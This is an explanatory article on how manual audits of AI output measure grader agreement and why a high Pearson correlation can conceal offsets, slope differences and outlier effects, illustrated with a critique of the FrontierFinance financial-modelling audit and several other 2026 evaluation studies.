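# Grader agreement as a check on manual audits of AI output, and what a high Pearson correlation can conceal

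## What does it mean for a manual audit of AI output to be reliable?

A manual audit is an evaluation in which people inspect and score an AI system's output by hand. Researchers use one when a program can't determine whether the work is good. For example, a script can check the sums in a spreadsheet that values a company, but judging whether the spreadsheet is fit to send to a client takes training in finance. Because the scores depend partly on who gives them, researchers often have several people score the same work and report how well the scores match. They commonly use the Pearson correlation, written r, for this, and a value close to 1 seems reassuring.

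A typical audit covers a sample of outputs because grading is slow. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that grading AI-built financial models took more than two and a half hours per task. Someone with experience in the field writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. One criterion might give ten points if the forecast contains no hard-coded values, meaning numbers typed into cells where a formula should compute them. Some rubrics also have a gate, a rule that fails a piece of work or caps its score for one serious fault, regardless of its other points. Primary graders, who do the routine scoring, score each output on every criterion, and the sum or weighted average of the points is its total score. A lead expert, usually more senior, then either scores the same outputs or checks the graders' scorecards, and the expert's scores serve as the standard.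 An expert who starts from a finished scorecard will tend to end up near it, so a close match means less than it would if the expert had started from a blank rubric.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement is how close two graders' scores for the same work are to being identical. Reliability is how well scores tell pieces of work apart despite grading error. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026), in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, observe that researchers often use the two words interchangeably although they mean different things. They express reliability as the variability between the things being measured divided by the total variability of all the measurements. Reliability is therefore high when most of the spread in the scores comes from real differences between workbooks rather than from the graders.

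Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of the scores for a proposed use, so a test can be valid only for a particular use. Shepard (2016) takes this definition from the testing standards of three American professional bodies in education and psychology.

Suppose two graders score three workbooks: a budget, a loan schedule and a company valuation. One grader gives them 60, 70 and 80, and the other gives 50, 60 and 70. Agreement is poor, since the graders are ten points apart every time. But both put the workbooks in the same order with the same gaps, so either grader's scores distinguish the three equally well. The constant ten-point difference, or offset, should count as grading error only if someone will compare one grader's scores with the other's.

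Now suppose one grader scores the three workbooks 70, 71 and 70, and the other scores them 71, 70 and 71. The graders agree to within a point on every workbook, but their scores are useless for telling the workbooks apart.

The scores for the valuation, which both graders in the original example liked best, could still lack validity. If the rubric gives points only for correct figures, the valuation could score highly even if every value is hard-coded and changing the interest rate updates nothing else. The high scores would be fair evidence that the figures are right but very poor evidence that a client could work with the file. Comparing the two graders would not reveal the problem, because neither made a mistake.

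AI researchers don't all use "reliable" in the same way. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of how researchers score AI agents on customer-service tasks, equates reliability with agreement under the same conditions. It distinguishes this from construct validity, which is agreement with what the measure is meant to capture. The study also separates three aspects of the quality of an agent's work: whether it handled the task, whether it respected the company's policy, and whether it was right to commit to an action. A single "success" score may track some of these much more closely than others. When a paper calls its grading reliable, the reader therefore has to check which statistic that claim is based on.

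### Pearson's r, worked by hand

The Pearson correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, whatever the line's slope and height. Write $x_i$ for the lead expert's score on workbook $i$, $y_i$ for the primary grader's, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for their averages. Let $\Delta x_i = x_i - \bar{x}$ and $\Delta y_i = y_i - \bar{y}$ be the distances of the two scores from those averages. Then

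$$r = \frac{\sum \Delta x_i \, \Delta y_i}{\sqrt{\sum (\Delta x_i)^2 \times \sum (\Delta y_i)^2}}$$

For each workbook, we subtract each grader's average from that grader's score and multiply the two differences. The sum of these products is large and positive when both graders score above their own averages on the same workbooks and below them on the same workbooks. The denominator scales the sum to between −1 and 1.

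Here are five workbooks. Both graders happen to average 70.

| Workbook | Expert | Grader | Expert's distance from 70 | Grader's distance from 70 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 52 | −20 | −18 | 360 |
| B | 60 | 66 | −10 | −4 | 40 |
| C | 70 | 68 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| D | 80 | 84 | 10 | 14 | 140 |
| E | 90 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 200 |

The products sum to 740. The expert's squared distances sum to 1,000 and the grader's to 640, and the square root of 1,000 × 640 is 800, so r = 740 / 800 = 0.925. That is a high correlation by most standards, but the expert picks E as the best workbook and the grader picks D.

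Now suppose the grader takes 15 points off every score, giving 37, 51, 53, 69 and 65. The grader's average also falls by 15, so each score's distance from the average is unchanged and r is still 0.925. If the grader instead halves every original score, the distances halve, the numerator drops to 370, the denominator drops to 400, and r is again 0.925, although the workbook the expert scored at 90 now has a 40. In general, r does not change when one adds a constant to a grader's scores or multiplies them by a positive constant, as *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write web pages, notes beside the formula.

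In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026) conclude that strong association is necessary for agreement but not sufficient, since two graders' scores can correlate perfectly and still differ by a constant. Strong association is necessary only when the work varies enough in quality. If one grader gives three pieces of work 70, 71 and 70, and another gives them 71, 70 and 71, the two agree to within a point, but their Pearson correlation is −1.

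### From a correlation to trust in the scores

The argument that audits build on such a figure is short:

1. The primary graders' scores correlate highly with the lead expert's and with one another's.
2. So the graders apply the rubric consistently.
3. So readers can trust the scores.

Only the correlation is a statistical result. Anyone with the scores can recompute it and, if there are enough pieces of work, estimate its margin of error.

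Inferring consistent use of the rubric from a high correlation is partly a statistical step and partly a judgement about how the audit ran. Krumdick and colleagues make this inference when they read their correlations as showing "a high level of consistency in applying the rubric". Their reading is reasonable, because graders who scored at random would not produce a high r, but a high r can have other causes. Two graders might both react to how finished a workbook looks and fill in the criteria to match. They might have talked, or seen each other's marks. They might deduct points on different criteria and arrive at similar totals. Ruling these out requires facts about the procedure. For example, Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues had their graders work in an interface that hid the other graders' scores, which rules out copying from displayed marks but not the other explanations.

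Consistent grades are trustworthy only if the rubric rewards the right things, the graders can recognise them, and the sample resembles the work people care about. Agreement statistics don't test any of these conditions. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives the example of AI agents that researchers test on simulated customers. If the simulated customers behave unlike real ones, graders may agree perfectly about how well an agent served them and still not have measured how well it would serve real customers.

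Careful researchers can pass over this gap in a single sentence. After reporting high correlations and several other high coefficients, Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues conclude that their instructors' marks form a "reliable and valid reference standard". The coefficients support "reliable", but the evidence for "valid" is separate. It is decent evidence, since experienced instructors wrote the rubric and refined it over several terms based on the mistakes students actually made.

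### What the scores are for

The same researchers also state that the statistic must fit the intended decision. Audited scores serve at least four kinds of decision, and Krumdick and colleagues used theirs for all four. The harsh grader from the worked example, whose scores are all 15 points lower, shows why these decisions require different kinds of agreement.

When an audit ranks AI systems, the harsh grader's severity cancels out if that grader marks every system's work. The order and spacing of the scores matter here, and r reflects both, but systems with close scores can still swap places, as workbooks D and E did.

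If one grader scores the same work 15 points lower than an expert does, and that grader marks the AI's workbooks while the expert marks the people's, the AI will look 15 points worse even when the work is equally good. A fair comparison needs the same graders for both groups, or graders who are equally strict. Pearson's r doesn't measure whether graders are equally strict, because subtracting 15 points from all of one grader's scores leaves it unchanged.

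When an audit is used to decide whether work is acceptable, graders need to agree on which work passes, especially near the pass mark. With a pass mark of 60, the expert passes four of the five workbooks and the harsh grader passes two.

A manual audit can be used to validate an automated judge, an AI model that scores work against a rubric in place of a person. The judge is then assessed by how closely its scores match the human ones. If the human scores are erratic, even a good judge will seem inaccurate, and if they are biased, the judge that matches them best will share the bias. So the human scores have to be right for individual pieces of work as well as in their general order.

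A claim of reliability can be limited to the use that the evidence supports. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a benchmark built on business-school cases, compares automated scores with those of people trained in grading such cases and finds a rank correlation (a correlation between the two orderings) of only 0.54. The paper concludes that the automated grading is fit for tracking relative progress across models. That is defensible at 0.54 because errors on single answers tend to cancel when averaged over many questions, as long as the automated grading is not biased towards particular models. The same correlation would be weak support for telling a user that a particular answer was acceptable.

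### Four reports from 2026

Some papers report very little about their graders. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for the matches graders would reach by chance. Caban picked the papers to illustrate the main failings, so this share can't be generalized to the whole field. The correlations that researchers do report vary widely.

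*Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (Gohr, Lawn and colleagues, 2026) used human marks to test an AI teaching assistant. Three students who had taken a first-year module at Imperial College London wrote 65 solutions, some with deliberate mistakes. One marker graded all of them from 0 to 5, and two others graded half each. The correlation (r) between these two independent sets of marks was 0.49. A co-author then reviewed every disagreement and set the final mark.

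In the Linux study, three instructors independently graded 1,200 answers from an operating-systems exam, and r was 0.949. The difference from the mathematics markers' 0.49 probably has more to do with the material than with the graders' diligence. A Linux command is short, and the rubric listed accepted solutions and common errors, with the deduction for each error. The mathematics markers had to read proofs, and they had one general description for each mark, such as a correct approach with significant errors or gaps.

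*Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026) reports r = 0.90 between two instructors who graded machine-learning homework without seeing each other's scores. The 130 pairs of scores come from only five students answering 26 questions each, and scores from one student's notebook are not independent of one another. The two instructors had also built the grading system under test. The paper describes the comparison as descriptive only.

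The highest of the four figures, 0.951, is the correlation between an AI model's scores and the average of two human graders' scores. It comes from *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment in which 1,174 adults in Argentina answered a business email, some with an AI assistant. The model graded the replies, and two economics students regraded 117 of them by hand. Individually, the students' scores correlated with the AI's at 0.918 and 0.950. These correlations are good evidence that the AI ordered the replies much as the students did, but they do not measure how well the students matched each other.

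In all four reports, graders scored work by people. Graders can agree much less when they score AI output. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on decisions that European executives face, reports an r between evaluators of 0.29 for rubric scores and 0.52 when evaluators only ticked off which checklist items an answer covered.

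## What did the FrontierFinance audit measure, and what do its correlations show?

FrontierFinance is a set of 25 financial-modelling tasks. Each requires building a complete spreadsheet to forecast a company's finances or work out whether a deal makes sense. Krumdick and colleagues, who work at the AI company Kensho and its parent S&P Global, published it in April 2026. The dataset they later released includes the paper's human-graded scores. A separate benchmark with the same name, *FrontierFinance: A Challenging Benchmark for Measuring Frontier Intelligence of Finance Agents* (August 2026), scores written answers to investment-research questions.

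### The thirty workbooks

The tasks cover five kinds of financial model, with five companies or deals for each. A three-statement model links a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement and projects them into future years. A discounted cash flow model estimates what a company is worth from the cash it is expected to generate. The other three kinds deal with mergers, lending, and leveraged buyouts, in which an investor buys a company largely with borrowed money.

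In one buyout task, the builder works for an investment firm that may buy the games publisher Electronic Arts at $210 a share. The builder must take past results from the company's official filings, forecast five more years, calculate how fast the company could repay each loan, and write a slide presentation recommending for or against the deal. The instructions forbid constants inside forecast formulas, so a reader can trace every calculated cell back to a labelled assumption.

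Krumdick and colleagues had people grade only ten of the tasks, two of each kind. Each task had three workbooks, one by a finance professional, one by GPT-5.4 and one by Opus 4.6. The professionals had two to five years of experience, including two or three years of building financial models. They volunteered their time and received the same instructions and rubric as the AI systems, but worked without the plug-ins they normally use, which may have slowed them down or made their workbooks somewhat worse. They took 18.3 hours per task on average, while each AI system averaged less than one hour.

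### How the rubric awards points

Each kind of model has its own rubric, designed by a finance professional. Each criterion has a few fixed levels, with a description of the work that earns each one. In the buyout rubric, for example, past results earn 50 points if every value matches the filings exactly and 40 if the only discrepancies are immaterial, such as rounding. Material errors lower the score to 20 if they affect minor lines and 10 if they affect core lines such as revenue. Systematic errors lower it to zero. Krumdick and colleagues designed the levels to reflect how much effort a mistake takes to fix, so mistakes that take a person longer to fix lose more points.

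Another criterion, transparency and auditability, gives 30 points if a reader can quickly trace any number to its source. A workbook with minor problems gets 20. One with frequent hard-coded values or scattered assumptions gets 10 if these slow checking but don't prevent it.

The top levels in the buyout rubric add up to 940 points. Of these, 85 points, or about 9%, are for model engineering and reviewability, which includes transparency, formatting and balance checks. This share understates the weight of construction quality, because criteria in other categories also reward it. For instance, interest expense earns full points only if a formula draws it from the debt schedule. Still, if two graders differ only on transparency, with one giving 30 points and the other 20, their totals differ by about one percentage point.

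Before scoring a workbook, the grader applies a gate that gives an automatic zero for using the wrong filings or mixing up fiscal periods. Krumdick and colleagues write that the gate should also catch workbooks that have only static values and no formulas, but the gate in the buyout rubric covers only filings and periods.

### Who graded what

The paper's main text says "domain experts" did the grading. According to the appendix, a finance expert graded the ten human-built workbooks, and a team of trained financial data annotators graded the twenty AI-built ones. The annotators were the audit's primary graders and were colleagues of the researchers. They had finance degrees and two to three years of experience with financial data, but their expertise was mainly in building templates, not in constructing financial models from scratch.

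Two primary graders scored each merger, lender and discounted cash flow workbook, and three scored each three-statement and buyout workbook. That makes 48 scorecards. A finance analyst guided the graders and verified their scorecards.

| Builder | Average score (%) | Lowest and highest | Better rebuilt than repaired | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 77.2 | 67.6–88.6 | 1 of 10 | A finance expert |
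| GPT-5.4 | 70.9 | 49.2–80.6 | 2 of 10 | Annotators |
| Opus 4.6 | 61.8 | 35.3–76.1 | 6 of 10 | Annotators |

The professionals scored higher on average, but GPT-5.4 outscored the professional on three of the ten tasks and Opus 4.6 on two. The "better rebuilt" column shows how many workbooks, judging from the graders' reviews, would take longer to fix than to rebuild from scratch.

It is unclear how workbooks that failed the gate were scored. They should get a zero under the rubric, and the results table marks their scores in red, according to its caption, but the lowest score in the table is 35.3. If any workbook did fail, the published averages include points that it should have lost.

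### What the correlations support

Krumdick and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.965 between the primary graders and the lead expert, and 0.986 among the primary graders. Both correlations are higher than those in most of the audits described above, and they rule out careless or random grading.

Chance is not a good explanation either. Suppose the researchers correlated total scores for the 20 AI-built workbooks. The usual way to get a margin of error for r is to convert it to a quantity that behaves more like a normal distribution:

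$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1.965}{0.035} \approx 2.01$$

The standard error of z is $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, which is about 0.24 for 20 workbooks. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back to a correlation gives a 95% interval of about 0.91 to 0.99, and even the lower end is a strong correlation.

The published scores also let us roughly convert 0.965 into points. Scores for the 20 AI-built workbooks span 45 points, with a standard deviation of about 13. If the expert's scores are spread about as widely, they typically lie about $13 \times \sqrt{1-0.965^2} \approx 3.4$ points from the straight line that best predicts them from the graders' scores. So the audit gives some confidence that a workbook at 75 is better than one at 50, but little that one at 73 is better than one at 71.

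The graders' agreement is good support for a rough ranking of AI-built work. It especially helps the comparison between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, because the same team graded both and any strictness the whole team shared cancels out. Grading error is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-5.4's 9.1-point lead. The small number of tasks is a bigger worry. If we treat the ten tasks as a random sample, the 95% interval for the lead runs from about −2 to 20 points, and even perfect agreement between graders would not narrow it much.

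The primary graders agreed with one another slightly more (0.986) than with the expert (0.965). We would expect this if they had similar training and tended to miss the same things, but the difference is too small to draw a conclusion from so few workbooks.

Krumdick and colleagues report that the expert's and the graders' scores largely matched in categories such as data retrieval and source compliance. The disagreements were rarely about numerical correctness and mostly about whether a workbook was built in a way that made it verifiable, maintainable and reliable. The researchers don't say how many criteria were disputed, so there could have been a handful or hundreds.

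The researchers conclude from the audit that both AI systems are good at extracting information from documents and bad at building robust, auditable workbooks. The graders and the expert agreed most about data retrieval, where the AI did well, and least about construction quality, which is the researchers' main criticism.

The FrontierFinance audit may well be right that AI-built workbooks have construction problems. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 AI agents on building financial spreadsheets from scratch, with a different rubric and an automated judge for most of its criteria. A workbook passed only if it answered every question correctly and broke very few quality criteria, and the best agent passed 16% of the tasks. Many failures were numerical, but the agents also produced timelines that were hard to change and formulas that were hard to audit. These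 results support the audit's general finding, but they can't show whether its scores measured construction problems accurately.

### What the researchers leave unstated

Medical researchers have had a checklist for agreement studies, the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies, since 2011. Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies*, advise researchers to settle the checklist's main statistical questions before collecting data. Its items include the number of raters, the number of things they rated, and a measure of statistical uncertainty. The version in *Handheld Dynamometer for Hamstring Strength Test Using Two Different Hand Placements/Methods*, a study of strength measurement, also covers any blinding and whether the raters worked independently.

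Krumdick and colleagues report the graders' training and the number of graders per workbook, but not the total number of graders, the number of score pairs behind each correlation, or a margin of error.

Nor do they state what they correlated. It could be the total scores of workbooks, the scores for whole categories, or the scores for single criteria. The 0.91 to 0.99 interval above holds only for 20 workbook totals. If the researchers used single criteria, there would be far more pairs, but many would come from the same workbook and would not be independent. The criteria also carry different numbers of points, and this alone can produce a high r. Here is an invented example with four criteria from the buyout rubric:

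| Criterion | Maximum | Expert | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past results match the filings | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Transparency and auditability | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Switch for the circular interest calculation | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Quality of the slide memo | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The expert and the grader disagree on every line, yet r is 0.87, mainly because both give more points where more are available. If we first divide each score by its maximum, r falls to −0.23. Workbook totals can inflate r in the same way, since the maximum varies between kinds of financial model. Converting totals to percentages, as the researchers did in their results table, avoids the problem. They don't say whether they also did this for the correlations.

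Krumdick and colleagues also don't say whether the lead expert scored the workbooks independently, from a blank rubric. According to the appendix, the analyst verified finished scorecards. If the analyst was the lead expert and the 0.965 correlation compares the scorecards before and after verification, it measures only how rarely the analyst changed a mark.

The same question arises for the 0.986 correlation among the graders. Krumdick and colleagues say the grading took more than 2.5 hours per task and more than 50 hours overall. Twenty workbooks at 2.5 hours each would take 50 hours, but 48 separate scorecards at that pace would take 120. The graders may have done some of the work together, or the researchers may have counted each workbook once, however many people scored it. If the graders discussed their marks, their high correlation would be much less surprising.

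The appendix mentions a finance expert who graded the human-built workbooks, a finance analyst who verified the scorecards, and a lead expert whose scores served as the standard. These may be one person or three. The researchers also don't report separate correlations for each category, which would show how far agreement drops for construction quality. They also leave out the average difference between the expert's scores and the graders', which would help with the audit's most serious weakness, the comparison between people and AI.

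### Different graders for people and AI

The finance expert graded the work of people, and the annotators graded the work of AI systems, so any consistent difference in how strictly they grade affects the comparison between people and AI. Statisticians call this confounding. Who did the grading varies with who did the work, so the data can't show which of them caused a difference in scores.

Let $d$ be the number of points by which the annotators' scores for an AI-built workbook exceed those the finance expert would have given it, on average. Then

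$$\text{gap under one grader} = \text{published gap} + d$$

The published gap between the professionals and GPT-5.4 is 6.3 points. If the annotators were 5 points more lenient than the expert, so that $d = 5$, the expert would have found a gap of 11.3 points. If they were 5 points stricter, the gap would have been 1.3 points, and if they were 7 points stricter, GPT-5.4 would have been 0.7 points ahead. The correlation with the expert would be 0.965 in every case, because a constant offset doesn't change r.

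The direction of the offset is hard to guess. People who rarely build financial models from scratch might grade too generously because they miss a broken link between two sheets, or too harshly because they take points off for an unfamiliar layout that an experienced modeller would accept. The researchers don't report whether graders knew who or what had built each workbook, although the graders could easily have worked it out from this division of labour. An expert who knows that a fellow professional spent 20 hours on a workbook may grade it more leniently.

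The analyst's verification may have reduced the offset. If the same person graded the human-built workbooks and corrected the scorecards for the AI-built ones, the final scores would be closer to a single standard. But if the researchers calculated r from the corrected scorecards, the corrections would also have raised r. Readers would need the scores from before and after the analyst's changes to judge whether the comparison was fair and how independent the graders were.

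The 6.3-point gap is also uncertain because it varies widely between tasks, from 28 points in the professional's favour to nearly 8 in GPT-5.4's. Treating the ten tasks as a random sample gives a 95% interval of about −2 to 14 points, before allowing for any offset. Krumdick and colleagues nevertheless conclude that even a gap of about 6% is a critical threshold for professional usefulness, because such differences often reflect failures of integrity and auditability. Their scores are too uncertain to support that conclusion. The 15.4-point gap between the professionals and Opus 4.6 is more reliable, since the annotators would have had to be about 15 points stricter than the expert to account for all of it.

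The counts of workbooks better rebuilt than repaired, six for Opus 4.6 and one for the professionals, have the same problem. The difference is striking, but the counts rest on the graders' reviews, and the annotators had little experience building such workbooks from scratch. The two correlations cover only scores, so they don't show whether the expert would have agreed about which workbooks to rebuild.

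Even the descriptions of typical faults may depend partly on who reviewed the workbooks. Krumdick and colleagues describe the human-built workbooks as mechanically sound but sometimes with simplistic forecasts, and the AI-built ones as poorly constructed. An experienced modeller may take working formulas for granted and concentrate on the assumptions, while someone who builds templates may look first at the structure. The contrast is probably real to some extent, since the examples of faulty construction are specific, but the audit can't show how much of it comes from the workbooks and how much from the reviewers.

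Gerke and colleagues describe a Danish medical study with a similar problem. Two raters assessed coronary artery samples under a microscope, and a third assessed scans of the same arteries. The third rater's results differed systematically from those of the other two, which the researchers could see because they had both sets of measurements for the same arteries. But because a different person used each method, it was doubtful whether the comparison meant anything, and as far as Gerke and colleagues know, the researchers never reported their agreement analysis. In FrontierFinance, comparing the expert's and annotators' scores for the same AI-built workbooks could also reveal an offset, if the lead expert and the finance expert were the same person.

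A later study, *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), avoids the confounding by applying the same scoring rules to company valuations built by 55 people and 24 AI agents. Code decided about half of the individual checks, and a fixed AI judge handled most of the rest. Senior analysts averaged 88.3 out of 100, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. The best agent scored 53.4. It was built on Claude Fable 5, a newer model than either of those in the FrontierFinance audit.

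These results make it more believable that experienced professionals outperformed the AI systems in FrontierFinance, though the tasks and scoring differ too much to confirm the 6.3-point gap. The size of such a gap also depends on which people represent "human experts". The best agent scored 35 points below the senior analysts, 13 below the juniors and 10 above the students. Every agent Lu and colleagues tested did better on mechanical construction than on financial judgement, whereas Krumdick and colleagues found that construction was the AI systems' main weakness. The newer agents may be better at construction, or the automated checks may have applied a lower standard to it than the FrontierFinance graders did.

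## How can scores correlate almost perfectly and still differ?

Two graders can differ because one is stricter throughout, because one spreads scores more widely, or because they disagree case by case. For any set of paired scores, the average squared difference splits exactly into these three parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum (x_i-y_i)^2 = (\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2 + (s_x-s_y)^2 + 2\,s_x s_y\,(1-r)$$

Here $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the two graders' standard deviations, calculated by dividing by n. Pearson's r appears only in the last term. If r is 1, that term is zero, but the first two can still be any size. The last term multiplies 1 − r by both standard deviations, so the same r can occur with small disagreements in one audit and large ones in another.

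### Offset and slope

The two graders in the first section gave scores ten points apart on each of three workbooks, yet their scores have a correlation of exactly 1. Kroll and Kraus (2024), in *Optimizing the role of human evaluation in LLM-based spoken document summarization systems*, explain that such offsets are to be expected because each rater has a personal idea of what a 4 out of 5 means, especially if the raters haven't seen practice examples first.

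A difference in slope is harder to notice. Suppose the expert gives five workbooks 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and a grader who avoids extreme scores gives them 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80. Both average 70 and r is again 1, so neither the correlation nor a comparison of averages shows a problem. But the grader scores the worst workbook ten points too high and the best ten points too low. If the pass mark is 55, the grader passes a workbook that the expert fails.

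The relationship between two graders' scores may also be curved. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which compares AI and human ratings of teaching, gives the example of two raters who agree about very good and very bad lessons but not about middling ones. The paper uses distance correlation, a statistic that can detect relationships of any shape. It helps show whether two raters respond to the same things, but it doesn't measure agreement either, since it equals 1 in both examples above.

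### A few extreme scores

Suppose two graders score ten workbooks. Two of the workbooks fail a gate and get zero from both graders. Each of the other eight gets either 67 or 73 from each grader, and all four combinations occur twice:

| Workbooks | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 67 | 73 |
| 2 | 73 | 67 |
| 2 | 73 | 73 |

The correlation (r) between the two graders' scores is zero among the eight workbooks that passed the gate, but 0.99 across all ten. Both graders gave the two workbooks that failed a zero. Since each grader's average is 56, each of these workbooks adds 56 × 56 = 3,136 to the sum of products in the formula for r, and together they supply 80% of the total.

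The 0.99 accurately describes the scores for these ten workbooks, since the graders agree completely about which two are unusable. But spotting that a workbook uses the wrong year's accounts may take little judgement, and the 0.99 isn't evidence that the graders can tell a decent workbook from a good one. Spearman's correlation, which uses each score's rank instead of its value, is only 0.56 here.

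*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) reports a real case of this kind, although it involves two measures of students' programs rather than two graders. An AI reviewer scored the quality of the code, and automated tests checked whether it worked. For 162 submissions to one exercise, the two scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.236 and a rank correlation of 0.017. Most students scored 100 on the tests, and a few low scores produced nearly all of the Pearson correlation. A margin of error would not have exposed this, because the usual 95% interval for the Pearson figure, about 0.08 to 0.38, seems to rule out zero. The paper uses rank correlation as its main statistic partly because single extreme values affect it less.

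### The two lowest scores in FrontierFinance

The scores that Krumdick and colleagues published for the 20 AI-built workbooks include no zeros, but two are far below the rest. Opus 4.6's three-statement model of the drug company Merck scored 36.5, and its buyout model of the pharmacy chain Walgreens scored 35.3. These two scores account for about 58% of the variance of the 20 scores.

To see how much they could have raised the reported 0.965, suppose, as in the previous section, that it compares workbook totals and that the expert's scores are spread as widely as the graders', with a standard deviation of about 13. The differences between them then have a standard deviation of

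$$s_d = s\sqrt{2(1-r)} = 13.0 \times \sqrt{0.07} \approx 3.4 \text{ points}$$

Without the two lowest workbooks, the standard deviation of the scores falls to 8.2. If the graders' scatter around the expert stays the same, the correlation becomes

$$r = 1-\frac{s_d^2}{2s^2} = 1-\frac{3.43^2}{2\times 8.19^2} \approx 0.91$$

Leaving out the next lowest workbook as well, GPT-5.4's model of the cloud company Rackspace at 49.2, would bring it down to about 0.86.

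These correlations are still high, so the extreme scores raise the figure but aren't the only reason it is high. The true values would be higher if the graders and the expert disagreed most about the two worst workbooks, because they would then have agreed more closely on the other 18 than this calculation assumes.

The same scatter implies that the expert's score for a workbook would usually fall within about 6.7 points of the graders' score, once any constant offset is removed. Seventeen of the 20 workbooks scored between 58.7 and 80.6, so a difference of 6.7 points can move a workbook past several others in the ranking.

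The calculation doesn't apply if Krumdick and colleagues correlated scores for categories or single criteria, or if they entered zeros for workbooks that failed the gate. Those zeros would have raised r much more than the two low scores did.

Because r depends on how widely the scores are spread, a correlation from one audit is a poor predictor of the same graders' correlation in another. With a scatter of 3.4 points between graders, r would be 0.965 for workbooks whose scores have a standard deviation of 13, about 0.76 if the standard deviation were 5, and about 0.35 if it were 3.

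Researchers can deliberately widen the spread of scores by how they choose their sample. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares human and AI ratings of how language models behave. It drew its 300 samples from the low, middle and high thirds of the AI judges' scores, and notes that this raised the agreement figures. Even so, the correlations for single samples ranged only from 0.14 to 0.60. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for language models, also balanced its sample across score bands. It treats agreement within a single band as uninformative about validity, because the result mostly reflects the narrow range of scores.

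A sample should vary in quality about as much as the work people will use the scores to compare. If a bank wants to choose between workbooks that are all roughly competent, the correlation among competent workbooks is the relevant one.

### Criteria worth different amounts

If an audit correlates scores for single criteria, the unequal maximum points described in the previous section can produce a near-perfect correlation by themselves.

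Suppose half of the criteria are worth 50 points and half are worth 5. Scores on the large criteria average 40, with a standard deviation of 5, and scores on the small ones average 4, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Within each group, the two graders' scores are completely uncorrelated. The average over all criteria is 22, so both groups lie 18 points from it, and

$$r = \frac{18^2}{18^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(5^2+0.5^2)} = \frac{324}{336.6} \approx 0.96$$

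The correlation is high because both graders give more points to 50-point criteria than to 5-point ones, a difference already built into the rubric. If we divide each score by its maximum, the 5-point and 50-point criteria both average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and r falls to zero.

The correlation would also look precise. An audit with 20 workbooks and 30 criteria has 600 pairs of scores, so the usual 95% interval would be about 0.96 to 0.97, but that interval does not correct for the effect of the unequal maximum scores.

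### Close scores with a low correlation

Too little spread in the scores can also hide agreement, as it did for the first section's scores of 70 and 71. If every 67 became 97 and every 73 became 99 for the eight workbooks that passed the gate in the example above, the correlation would still be zero, but the graders would never be more than two points apart.

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), sixteen managers and an automated judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated AI-written advice on ten business decisions from 1 to 5. On actionability, meaning how easily a manager could act on the advice, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the managers' average was 0.530, which was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute this weak result to scores near the top of the scale, with the managers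 averaging 4.61 and the judge 4.10.

That may be right, but the averages don't establish it. The managers gave an even higher average, 4.66, for how well the advice respected the constraints of the task, yet the rank correlation for those scores was 0.898. A lack of spread restricts a correlation, and a high average is only a hint that spread is lacking. Chance could also explain the difference between the two correlations, since there were only ten decisions. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.15 to 0.87 for the actionability result and from 0.62 to 0.98 for the constraint result, so the two could have the same underlying correlation.

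The average rank correlation across all pairs of managers was only 0.158. They may have disagreed seriously about which advice was good, or many pairs may have given mostly 4s and 5s and differed by at most one point, since the ratings averaged 4.58. The share of ratings that matched exactly or within one point would help distinguish these explanations.

### Statistics that measure agreement

The simplest alternatives to r measure disagreement in points. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which compares AI judges with human raters, reports two of them alongside r. The mean difference, or signed bias, is the average of one grader's score minus the other's. It shows which grader scores higher on average and by how much, but positive and negative differences cancel. The mean absolute error averages the sizes of the differences, so they can't cancel, but it doesn't show which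 grader is stricter.

Bland and Altman proposed the limits of agreement in 1986 for comparing methods of medical measurement. The limits are

$$\bar{d} \pm 1.96\,s_d$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the mean difference and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences are roughly normal, about 95% of them fall between these limits. The 6.7 points calculated for FrontierFinance are limits of this kind, centred on an offset that Krumdick and colleagues didn't report. Bland and Altman also recommended plotting each difference against the average of the two scores. A grader who uses half the scale then shows up as a sloping line of points.

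Lin's concordance correlation coefficient, from 1989, puts agreement on a scale from −1 to 1:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\,r\,s_x s_y}{s_x^2+s_y^2+(\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2}$$

Lin's concordance coefficient equals 1 only if both graders give every item the same score. Suppose one grader scores every item 10 points higher than the other, and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 10. Pearson's r is 1, but Lin's coefficient is 200 / 300, or 0.67.

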